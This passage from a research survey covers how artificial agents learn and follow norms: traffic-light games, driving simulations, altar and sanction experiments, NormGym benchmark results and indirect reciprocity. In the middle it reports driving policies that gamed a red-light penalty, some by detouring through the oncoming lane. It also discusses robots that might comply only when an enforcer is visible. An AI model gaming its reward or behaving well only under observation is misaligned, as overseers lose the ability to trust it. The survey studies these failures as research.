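| Many double reds | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.75 | No |
| Faulty, some double greens | 0% | 70% | 30% | 1.75 | Yes |

If the light shows double reds a third of the time, a driver who sees red faces even odds that the other driver has red too. Stopping and going then both have an average payoff of 2, so the driver has no reason to disobey, but would if double reds were any more frequent. In this version of the game, this light gives drivers the highest overall payoff possible without double greens. If the payoff for going while the other stops were above 4, double reds would have to be rarer for drivers to keep obeying.

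The light with double reds works only if each driver sees just their own lamp. If both drivers could see both lamps, a driver who saw two reds would know that the other was about to stop, and would go. A fully public light can therefore average at most 2.5. The better, double-red light also gives each driver less information about what the other will do, about 0.25 bits compared with 1 bit for the light that always lets one car go. Puelma Touzel concludes that signals must be correlated enough to coordinate the drivers but uncertain enough to make exploiting that coordination risky.

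The faulty light shows that a signal can be worth obeying and still do harm. A driver who sees green should go, because the other driver probably has red. But crashes lower the drivers' average to 1.75, below the 2 they would get without a light. Neither driver can do better by ignoring the light while the other still obeys it.

The theory assumes that each combination of signals occurs with a fixed frequency and that drivers have learned these frequencies. It also assumes that each driver expects the other to obey. Puelma Touzel therefore describes a norm as a pair of policies, one for what the driver should do and one for what the driver should expect of others.

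The meaning of the colours is a convention. If a light always shows green to one driver and red to the other, "go on red, stop on green" works just as well as the usual rule. Double reds favour the usual rule, because drivers who follow the opposite rule would both go and crash. Puelma Touzel also simulates populations in which norms with higher payoffs spread. When double reds are common, nearly all populations end up obeying the light. When they are rarer, a substantial share settle on the opposite rule.

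### Road rules that emerge in training

The theory shows that obeying a traffic light can be stable once drivers understand it, but not that learning agents will discover what the light is for. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*. They rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination quickly and smoothly, and penalised them for collisions and for leaving the road. The reward had no term for traffic lights.

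Each car sensed its surroundings up to 50 metres away with a simulated laser scanner. The researchers made the scanner unreliable by deleting a random share of its readings at every step. A car near a traffic light and facing it also received a number for the light's state. The cars didn't receive a colour, so the researchers had to watch the trained cars to work out which number they treated as red.

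A car alone at a crossing didn't need the light and ignored it. Cars trained in denser traffic violated the signal less often, and so did cars with noisier scanners. Cars that could see well could sometimes cross safely on red. This is consistent with the light being useful mainly as a substitute for seeing the other cars. But more noise did not always help. In a related lane-keeping experiment, cars trained poorly when the researchers deleted 75% of readings.

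These cars shared one policy network, and during training a critic saw all their observations. The experiment therefore shows that cars can learn to follow signals without a rule that requires it, but it does not show that they would do so if each learned separately.

Later driving research uses much larger simulations, in which copies of one policy usually share the road. Gigaflow, a 2025 system, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia. Their cars lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light.

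The researchers examined 110 red-light violations that one of their models committed on CARLA, a standard driving simulator. In about 84% of them, the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction, but the training penalty did not. In the other 16%, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. The cars had learned to avoid a red line, which was what the penalty measured.

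The way the lights worked in training may have encouraged this. The simulator switched off all lights in half of the episodes. In the rest, each light started in a random state and changed at random times. If the lights at a junction were not coordinated, a red light carried no information about the crossing traffic, and the penalty was the only reason to stop. Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, however. Sisask and colleagues believe that its lights and penalties worked in much the same way, and they don't know what explains the difference.

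The same cars faced no penalty for ignoring stop signs and stopped only when another car was approaching. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24% it gave way, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. These cars could see other vehicles up to 100 metres away, so, like Pal and colleagues' sharp-sighted cars, they could usually manage without the sign.

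*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving policy trained in simulations built from recordings of real traffic. The policy's input includes the state of the traffic lights. Its reward multiplies six scores that cover safety, compliance and comfort, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that small changes in reward weights can produce qualitatively different behaviour.

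### An altar that displays the rule

A driver can see a traffic light when it is needed, but other signals, such as a notice board or a court's published rulings, help only agents that go and consult them. Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) built a signal of the second kind in *Altared Environments* and trained agents that learned separately.

Sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each agent earns 1 point for eating a berry, or 2 if the berry is its favourite colour, which is red for half of the agents and green for the other half. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so the group does best if everyone plants one colour. Planting earns nothing, so agents are tempted to eat what others have planted.

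Agents can also "zap" one another, which costs the target 10 points. An agent's appearance shows which colour it planted last, or that it has eaten since and may be free-riding. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With free sanctioning, there is no approved colour, and an agent neither gains nor loses by zapping another.
- With a hidden rule, red is the approved colour, but nothing in the environment displays it. An agent gains 10 points for zapping an agent that isn't marked red and loses 10 for zapping one that is.
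- With the altar, the rewards are the same, but a 3×3 patch in the middle of the map displays the approved colour. Each agent has a memory slot that starts empty and stores what the altar shows when the agent steps on it.

With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. In the other two conditions, more than 95% of the berries ended up red. The agents with the altar earned the most throughout training, not counting gains and losses from zapping others. More of them planted red than in the hidden-rule group, which still contained several free-riders and agents that planted other colours. Wrongful zaps became rarer in both groups. Correct zaps became more common with the altar, while the hidden-rule agents largely stopped zapping.

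But the altar always showed red. The agents could have learned "plant red, and zap those who don't" from their rewards, without using what the altar displayed. The hidden-rule agents learned most of this without an altar. A display that never changes also carries no information about which colour is approved, so the memory slot could show only whether the agent had visited the altar. The altar group's better results therefore don't show that its agents could read a rule. The paper's appendix tracks the spread of red berries during training but doesn't test an altar with different content. Trivedi and colleagues leave altars that change or conflict to future research.

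A later version of the experiment does change the altar. In the conference tutorial *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues (2024) describe seven agents that harvest apples from six patches in three coloured zones. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so the agents can permanently destroy a patch. The rule permits harvesting in only one zone at a time, and zones with more apples are more likely to be chosen. When the apples in that zone fall below a threshold, the permitted zone and the altar's colour both change. If all the zones are badly depleted, the altar shows a yellow fire, which means nobody may harvest.

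This rule has a non-local trigger, because what an agent may do in one zone depends on apple stocks across the map. The comparison condition has the same rule and rewards but no altar. Agents with an altar earned significantly more as a group and depleted significantly fewer apples. They also made more correct sanctions and fewer incorrect ones, and learned to visit the altar regularly.

The agents can't have achieved these results by memorising one colour, because the permitted zone changes. Their regular visits to the altar also suggest that they were using it. A stronger test would make the altar show the wrong zone and check whether the agents follow it, as in the earlier tests that separate a cue from the dock.

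Even agents that read the altar may have learned only a separate response to each colour. Hadfield and colleagues ask whether agents can learn the general rule "punish what's on the altar", and propose testing this by moving trained agents to a different game with the same kind of altar. An agent with the general rule should adapt quickly, while one that had memorised responses to particular colours would have to learn from scratch.

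### Broadcasting facts about the whole group

A designer can add global information directly to what each agent observes, instead of making agents visit an altar. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) tests this on 900 agents in a grid. Each agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent sees only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

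The agents cooperated less when the researchers made them explore more, that is, choose more actions at random during training. The researchers then gave every agent the current exploration level, a rough measure of training progress, or both. The exploration level alone helped cooperation a little when exploration was low or moderate, but reduced it when exploration was high. The progress measure alone helped only within a narrow range. With both, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

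The amount of information alone does not easily explain this. Exploration declines on a fixed schedule, so either number largely reveals the other. During the final evaluation, learning has stopped and the exploration level is constant, so the numbers give the agents no new information. The benefit probably comes from how the extra inputs changed training. All 900 agents share one network, so these results may not carry over to agents that learn separately.

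*Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates 100 agents that trade with one another and give some of the beer they produce to humans. Each agent follows a short written constitution, and random changes to these constitutions can erode the agents' commitment to sharing. The global information is the mix of agent types in the whole population, and some agents, called pragmatic norm-enforcers, receive a signal about it. They give at least 50% of their beer to humans if their trading partner commits to sharing, and 30% otherwise.

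Humans received 4,334 units of beer with the pragmatic enforcers and 3,472 with an earlier type of norm-enforcer. However, the pragmatic enforcers had both an extra signal and a different constitution, so the comparison doesn't show how much the signal contributed. Even with the signal, the agents' commitment to sharing declined over time.

### Wrong and stale signals

When many agents rely on one signal, an error in that signal misleads them all at once. Suppose ten robots wait at ten entrances to the same dock. If each has its own cue that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, five or more will be wrong at once about 0.16% of the time. If all ten rely on one light that is right 90% of the time, all ten will be wrong 10% of the time. The average conformity rate is 90% in both cases, but the shared light is far more likely to cause a pile-up.

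The direction of the error matters too. A light stuck on green lets robots enter an occupied dock, while one stuck on red stops all deliveries. A designer who most wants to avoid collisions can make the light green only while it receives fresh reports that the dock is free, so that a broken sensor or cut cable turns it red.

Robots can also come to depend on the light, as they can on a queue. If the light never failed during training, they may have learned no other cue. Occasional faults in training would give them a reason to learn one, but if the light is wrong too often, they may learn to ignore it.

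A signal can also be correct when it appears but out of date when an agent acts on it. Take the busier dock from the previous section, which is occupied half the time and switches with probability 0.02 per step. If the light updates only every 20 steps, it is right about 85% of the time. If the robot also reads the light ten steps before it enters, that falls to 73%. Trivedi and colleagues' memory slot can go out of date in the same way, because an agent keeps the altar's last reading until it returns. If the altar can change, the agent has to weigh the time a visit takes against the risk of following an old rule.

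The issuer of a digital signal can sometimes withdraw it when it is no longer true. A research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the certificates that verify websites' identities, which the issuing authority can revoke. It proposes similar certificates for AI agents, as well as online services that agents could consult about distant facts, such as whether a valid court order exists. Revocation helps only if agents check again before they act, because an agent that stored last week's answer could be relying on a certificate that the authority has since revoked.

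### Competing signals

Two signals can fail to coordinate drivers even if both work perfectly. Suppose the crossing has two independent lights, each of which always shows green to exactly one driver. If one driver obeys the first light and the other obeys the second, each goes half the time, independently of the other. They earn 2 on average and crash a quarter of the time, exactly as they would with no light.

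The Knight First Amendment Institute's agenda accordingly argues that a group needs a single shared classification of which behaviour deserves punishment, clear and stable enough for people to predict what others will punish. Real societies contain many overlapping groups, such as workplaces and religious communities, each with its own rules, so they also need institutions that decide whose rules apply where. The US Constitution, for example, lets religious groups set some rules for their members but not others.

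A newcomer may have to work out which signal the group follows. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent, built with the language model GPT-4, that tries to do this. The agent joins a simulated farming village where one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers, whose behaviour is fixed in advance, harvest fruit and criticise those who pick the wrong kind.

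Before acting, the agent predicts whether the village would criticise an action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose predicted judgements match the village's. This method, called the weighted majority algorithm, typically reduces a source's weight by a fixed factor after every mistake. For example, suppose a robot chooses between two lights and halves a light's weight after each error. If one light is wrong twice in 20 observations and the other eight times, their weights fall from 1 to 1/4 and 1/256, so the robot gives the better light 64 times as much weight.

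In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the villagers ignored the call and criticised anyone who obeyed it. The agent with the module still often picked apples when there was one other villager, but almost never when there were five. With five, a similar agent without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples. In another experiment, several chieftains competed and the villagers followed one of them. The agent with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every version, while the agent without it often failed to settle on the right fruit.

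These results don't prove that the agent was following the chieftain. The villagers picked the fruit their chosen chieftain announced, so an agent that copied its neighbours would have scored just as well. A further test could distinguish the two explanations by having the chieftain announce a new fruit and checking what the agent picks before any villager has acted on the announcement.

The module also measures a signal's authority rather than its accuracy. This suits a rule about which fruit to harvest, where it only matters that everyone chooses the same one, but it is dangerous when the signal is supposed to report a fact. If every robot in the warehouse obeyed a light that was stuck on green, and none objected when others did the same, a newcomer with this module would learn to trust the broken light.

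## Can learners discover a non-local trigger from sanctions?

A newcomer can learn which light to obey by watching what the other robots punish. In an aisle without a light, punishment may be its only evidence that a dock rule exists.

Suppose nobody has told the robot the rule. It earns 1 point each time it enters the aisle, because entering leads to a delivery, but a supervisor program deducts points if the dock was occupied. Waiting earns nothing. To the robot, the penalties seem to follow a random 30% of its entries.

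### How large the penalty has to be

If the penalty is *p* points, entering earns 1 − 0.3*p* on average. This is positive when *p* is below 3.33, so the robot learns to go every time. When *p* is above 3.33, it learns to wait every time. The robot can't learn to wait only when the dock is occupied, whatever the penalty. Suppose a designer notices robots driving into the occupied dock and raises the penalty from 3 to 4. The robots learn to stop entering altogether, which ends both the violations and the deliveries, and conformity with the two-way rule falls from 70% to 30%.

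A cue helps by dividing the entries into two groups with different risks. When the queue is an accurate cue 90% of the time, the dock is occupied in 27 of every 34 episodes with a queue (79%) and 3 of every 66 without one (4.5%). Entering is worthwhile if the penalty is smaller than 1 divided by the probability that the dock is occupied. The robot enters when there is a queue only if the penalty is below 1.26, and enters when there is no queue if the penalty is below 22. With any penalty between 1.26 and 22, the robot learns to follow the cue.

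| Cue | Always goes if the penalty is | Follows the cue if the penalty is | Always waits if the penalty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 3.33 | – | above 3.33 |
| Right 60% of the time | below 2.56 | 2.56 to 4.5 | above 4.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | below 1.26 | 1.26 to 22 | above 22 |

A penalty of 3 recreates the earlier case of unequal penalties, in which following the 60% cue raises the robot's score but lowers conformity. A penalty of 2 avoids this problem. Compared with waiting, entering then gains 1 point if the dock is free and loses 1 point if it is occupied, so either kind of mistake lowers the score by the same amount. The policy that earns the most points is then also the one that conforms most often, whatever cue the robot has.

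These thresholds apply to a robot that has finished learning. While learning, it has to notice that penalties are more common when there is a queue. With the 90% cue, a few dozen entries are plenty. With the 60% cue, the robot loses points on 39% of its entries past a queue and 22% of the others. It would need about 110 entries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A real robot also has to find out which of the many things it sees is the cue.

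A large penalty can end this process too early. If the penalty is 10 points, the best policy is to follow the 90% cue, which earns 0.36 points per episode. But a robot that has not yet noticed the queue loses 2 points per entry on average, so it learns not to enter. It then receives no more penalties, but also no evidence that entering is fairly safe when there is no queue. It can recover only if it still tries the aisle occasionally.

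### Missed violations and mistaken penalties

The supervisor program had access to the state of the dock, but in many groups the members enforce the norms themselves, by honking, taking away points or giving the offender a bad reputation. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* points out that enforcement needs a process that detects when a norm applies and when somebody breaks it.

If enforcers catch only a share *d* of violations, a violator facing a penalty of *p* loses *d* × *p* on average. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) describes training as teaching an AI system that a forbidden act "costs something if noticed". If enforcers catch one violation in four, every threshold in the table becomes four times as high. The robot with no cue keeps entering until the penalty reaches 13.3, and the range of penalties that teaches a robot to follow the 90% cue becomes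 5 to 88.

A designer can compensate by quadrupling the penalty only if the chance of getting caught is unrelated to anything the robot can see. If the robot can see an enforcer parked beside the aisle, it may learn to wait only when the enforcer is there.

Mistaken penalties narrow the range of penalties that would teach the robot to follow the 90% cue. If enforcers catch 80% of wrongful entries but also penalise 10% of rightful ones, the range shrinks from 1.26–22 to about 1.5–7.6. The upper limit moves more than the lower one because nearly all entries without a queue are rightful, so most of the penalties the robot receives for them are mistakes. If enforcers penalised rightful and wrongful entries equally often, the penalties would carry no information about the dock, so no penalty could teach the robot to follow the cue.

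Enforcers make these mistakes partly because they have local views too. A robot at the aisle entrance sees who enters but not whether the dock is occupied, while a robot at the dock sees that it is occupied but not who enters the aisle.

Enforcers at the aisle might therefore rely on the queue and penalise every robot that drives past one. Any penalty above 1 point then teaches a learner to wait at every queue. If the queue correctly indicates what the dock rule requires only 60% of the time, the learner follows that rule only 60% of the time, yet never receives a penalty. A robot that avoids penalties is satisfying its enforcers, but they may be enforcing a different rule from the written one.

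Sanctions can also help robots that did nothing wrong. Leibo and colleagues distinguish sanctions from the numerical penalties of reinforcement learning because a sanction also shows everyone who sees or hears of it what the group disapproves of. In the warehouse, a robot that sees an accurate supervisor penalise another robot for entering could also learn that the dock was occupied a moment ago, and use that as a cue. But this cue becomes rarer as conformity improves, and disappears if no robot enters at the wrong time.

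### Three earlier experiments

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tried three ways for agents to learn norms they had not been told. The experiments differ in how much each agent sees and how much the group makes public.

| Experiment | What each agent sees | What is public | Was the norm's trigger hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food taboos | 15×15 cells around it | A mark on agents that broke a taboo, visible to others nearby | No, agents see a berry's colour before eating it |
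| Classifier Norm Model | 11×11 cells, mostly in front | Every decision to punish or not, with the punisher's view | No, an agent's colour shows its recent behaviour |
| Bayesian rule induction | The whole map | Everyone's actions | No |

The food-taboo experiment comes from *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022). An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describes a population of 12 agents with recurrent networks, each learning separately from its own rewards with an actor-critic method. Eight agents at a time forage for 1,000 steps among 24 types of berry. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to earn only 1 point per berry.

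Agents can hit one another with a beam that takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent using it. When the poisonous berry is taboo, an agent that eats one is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it can't. Hitting a marked agent earns the beam's user 15 points overall and removes the mark.

Without the taboo, the agents did not learn to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal. They did better with the taboo, and better still when a second taboo, which Koster and colleagues call a "silly rule", banned a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned, and in the middle of training they collected more reward as a group, even after subtracting what they lost through the extra punishing. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, but none with two did. Koster and colleagues attribute the benefit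 to the extra practice a second rule gives agents in learning how to punish.

In this experiment, the enforcer is the one that needs non-local information, because it has to know what another agent ate earlier. The mark makes that past event visible. The warehouse could similarly turn a robot red if it enters at the wrong time. Other robots could then punish accurately without seeing the dock, but a robot deciding whether to enter would still have no information about the dock.

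The Classifier Norm Model, from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, has no fixed list of taboos. Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent separately with A3C, another actor-critic method. The agents didn't share networks or rewards, but they did share a record of every time one agent could zap another, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped.

Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict, from a single image, whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent receives a small internal reward for zapping when its classifier predicts punishment, and an internal penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't. The aim is for agents to punish what the rest of the group punishes.

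Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model on the berry-planting game later used for the altar, and on a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where agents do best when they all clean the same kind. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. But the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early, so some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred.

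In the Clean Up game, when each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw itself, the group still earned more than a group without classifiers, but less than one with the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a local view supplies too few examples. They also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps, because otherwise the group's earnings rose quickly and then collapsed. One explanation they offer is that once agents stop doing something punishable, the classifiers get no more examples of it and stop classifying it as punishable.

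The model depends on a visible sign of what an agent has done, which in both games is the agent's colour. Under the dock rule, the classifier would receive images of robots entering the aisle, some followed by punishment and some not, but nothing in the images would distinguish the two groups.

The public record might also include the view of an enforcer that can see both the dock and the aisle. A classifier trained on those images could learn that entering is punishable when the dock is occupied. But the robot at the aisle still would not see the dock in its own view, so it could not use the classifier to tell when the rule applies.

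*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* replaces trial and error with inference, and its agents learn without sanctions. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiment, one learner joins three experienced agents that follow up to five norms, such as "if you're a cleaner, clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted". The learner considers 68 possible norms and starts by giving each a probability of 5%. When it sees another agent take action *a* in state *s*, it updates the probability of each norm ν using Bayes' rule:

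P(ν | *a*, *s*) ∝ P(*a* | *s*, ν) × P(ν)

To estimate P(*a* | *s*, ν), the learner works out how attractive each action would be to an agent that wanted apples but obeyed the norm. For example, an agent leaving a ripe apple on somebody else's land is evidence of a rule against taking it. The learner obeys any norm whose probability reaches 95%.

With five norms in force, the learner identified 83% of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. It sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because the other agents kept the river clean and it never saw anyone move when pollution was that high. It also tended to miss a real norm that required farmers to pay cleaners, probably because the farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaners.

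Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced agents with inexperienced newcomers at regular intervals. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each obligation applied only to agents in one role, so newcomers had fewer examples to learn from.

Every agent here can see the river's total pollution, which an agent with only a local view would miss. The dock example shows how much the method depends on this visibility. Suppose a learner watches well-informed robots that never make mistakes, and compares the hypothesis that they follow the dock rule with the hypothesis that they wait at random 30% of the time. If the learner can see the dock, three correct waits and seven correct entries are 1 / (0.3³ × 0.7⁷) ≈ 450 times as likely under the dock rule as under random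 waiting. Those ten observations raise the rule's probability from 5% to 96%.

If the learner can't see the dock, both explanations predict that robots wait 30% of the time, so the probability stays at 5% however long it watches. If it can see the 90% queue, it needs about 19 observations instead of 10 to be as confident that the waiting is not random, but it still can't tell whether the robots are following the dock rule or loosely following a queue rule.

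### NormGym: learning an arbitrary rule in full view

In NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, the newcomer enters a simulated public place, such as a café, with between five and nine other agents. It has to reach a counter, a seat or some other spot and then leave. It can see everyone's position and actions, and a red X appears for one step on any agent that breaks the norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a language model can't simply recall them from its training. They fall into four families:

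- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, which might be a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation norms (11) govern how agents share space. One allows at most one agent at a time in a marked zone.

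The newcomer has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm, and at least one other agent breaks it during that time. A language model writes down its best guess at the norm and updates it as it goes. It then uses its final guess in new episodes without revising it. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes the whole task without a violation, so a newcomer that stands still fails. The table gives joint success in the familiar café.

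| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| DQN, trained on one norm at a time | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
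| Best human result on each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and use the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does.

The hardest family varied by model. Claude Opus 5 was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at learning the shape of a queue but much worse at learning how agents shared space.

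Li and colleagues ran their imitation check on eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered. In this check, all the other agents have an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model's score stayed perfect on six of the eight norms. It did worse on two that forbade a particular door, and on one of them it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses. It never mistook the habit itself for the norm. This is reassuring, but the check did not cover norms the model had not already mastered.

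The models learned little from watching other agents. Their guesses improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six cells of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model revised this conclusion only after receiving a penalty itself. By contrast, most human participants said they relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

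The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations kept supplying new evidence. Their final guesses also contained many rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which used a completely different method, also tended to infer too many norms.

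This weakness would also matter for hidden triggers. For a robot in the aisle, the behaviour of better-informed robots may be the only cue to the state of the dock, and a robot that learns only from its own penalties would miss that cue.

Fine-tuning helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training, which combined choosing permissible actions with judging whether another agent's action broke the norm, raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%. The model improved far more on the exercises themselves, from 26.0% to 56.9% accuracy at choosing actions and from 53.4% to 83.6% at judging violations. But it still hardly changed its guesses after watching other agents. The experiment covered only this model, so the larger models might respond better to such training.

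The DQN agents show how penalties can stop an agent from acting at all. They lost 20 points for each violation and 5 for each collision, and gained 10 for reaching each of their two goals. The two versions of DQN completed 100% and 98.3% of the task in the café without the penalties, but only 10.7% and 16.0% with them. The penalized agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait.

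The robot at the aisle also stops moving when the penalty is too high given what it can observe. The DQN agents, however, could see everything relevant to most of the norms, and stopped because they had not learned which moves were safe. Extra rewards for approaching the goal got them moving again and raised task completion to 39.0% and 54.7%, but joint success stayed below 9%.

### The missing experiment

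In NormGym, the newcomer isn't told the rule but can see nearly everything the rule depends on. Its norm that at most one agent may occupy a marked zone is almost the same as the dock rule, except that the dock is in view. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark in which a planner must follow unstated social norms, also makes the evidence that a norm applies visible in the scene.

A few of NormGym's procedure norms do depend on the past. Under one, agents may sit only after visiting a marked zone, and under another they must pause after three moves in a row. Both concern the newcomer's own actions, and the language models had a record of their last ten steps. The DQN agents had no memory beyond seeing their previous move. They failed every test on procedure norms, including walking clockwise, which needs no memory, so a lack of memory can't fully explain their failures.

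A small change to the marked-zone norm would make it a test of a hidden trigger. The zone's occupants would have to stay invisible until the newcomer steps inside, and the zone would have to be free in some episodes. Currently, the zone is always full when the newcomer arrives and empties only after the newcomer reaches its edge, so a newcomer that has only learned to pause at the edge might pass the test.

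Searches of recent preprints found no study that trains decentralised learners on a norm with a hidden, remote trigger and then varies that trigger at test time. The closest is probably the apple-harvesting experiment with a changing altar, but it has no reported test in which the altar showed the wrong zone.

The dock rule would suit such a study because the best possible scores are known in advance. With a penalty of 2 points for entering at the wrong time, separately trained robots should reach 100% conformity if they can see the dock, 90% if they can see only the better queue, and 70% if they have no cue. If a robot scored 75% with the queue in view, its learning would explain the shortfall from 90%. Replacing the supervisor with other robots, each with its own local view, would then show how much conformity the group loses when its enforcers can't see the dock either.

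## What happens when a rule depends on what someone did elsewhere?

Enforcers who miss an offence can still punish it later if they find out who was responsible. Suppose a robot with a flat battery needs a tow to the charger. Towing means the helper makes one fewer delivery, but it lets the stranded robot make five more. The robots might have a norm of towing only those that have helped others. A robot that finds another one stranded then needs to know whether the stranded robot has helped others, perhaps at the far end of the building.

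Under some norms, an agent helps others who are in good standing, which depends on acts that the helper may not have seen. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity because the reward for helping comes from third parties rather than from whoever received the help. They have modelled it since the 1990s, making it one of the best-studied families of norms with a non-local trigger.

### The donation game

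The standard model is the donation game. Each round pairs two players at random, a donor and a recipient. The donor can help, which gives the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to the donor, or refuse. Refusing always saves the donor *c*, but if everyone refuses, nobody receives anything. Models usually include cooperators, who always help; defectors, who never do; and discriminators, who help only recipients with a good reputation.

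A norm in this model is a rule for how observers should judge the donor. In the simplest version, reputations are either good or bad, and the judgement depends on what the donor did and on the recipient's reputation. That gives four cases, so Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, write each norm as a list of four numbers, where 1 means that the donor gets a good reputation. Image Scoring is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Stern Judging is (1, 0, 0, 1). The table shows both, along with Simple Standing, a more tolerant norm.

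| What the donor did | Image Scoring | Stern Judging | Simple Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Bad | Good |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Image Scoring needs the least information, because an observer only has to see whether the donor helped. But anyone who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, so donors may help defectors to protect their own reputations. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later studies found that Image Scoring can't keep cooperation stable when players sometimes intend to help but fail.

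Stern Judging removes this problem by counting justified refusals as good, but observers then need to know whether a refusal was justified. To work out a robot's standing from scratch, an observer would need to know what the robot last did, to whom, and what standing that recipient had. The recipient's standing depends on its own last act and on the standing of the robot it dealt with, and so on back through the history of the warehouse. Good standing under this norm depends on earlier judgements, unlike the occupancy of the dock, which is a fact whatever anyone believes about it.

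### Public and private reputations

Most of the early theory avoids this difficulty by making reputations public. One observer sees each interaction and tells everyone else, so all players agree about who is good, even when the observer is mistaken. Under this assumption, Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that keep cooperation stable. These "leading eight" include Stern Judging and Simple Standing but not Image Scoring. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since worked out more generally which norms are stable under public reputations, allowing for several kinds of error.

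When reputations are private, each player keeps its own list of them. Two players who follow the same norm can then disagree about a donor because only one of them saw what happened, one of them misperceived it, or they already disagreed about the recipient.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, all follow Stern Judging and see every tow and every refusal. They all rate one another as good, except that A rates B as bad because it once mistook a tow by B for a refusal. None of them makes another mistake.

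1. A finds B stranded and refuses to tow it. By A's own ratings this is correct. The other three rate B as good, so they now rate A as bad.
2. C finds A stranded and refuses to tow it. B and D rate this as justified. But A still rates itself as good, so it now rates C as bad.
3. D finds C stranded and tows it. B and C approve, but by A's ratings D has helped a bad robot, so A now rates D as bad too.

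A now rates all the others as bad, and they all rate A as bad, even though every refusal was justified by the refusing robot's own ratings. Without more errors, the split is permanent, because the others see A refusing robots they rate as good, and A sees them towing robots it rates as bad.

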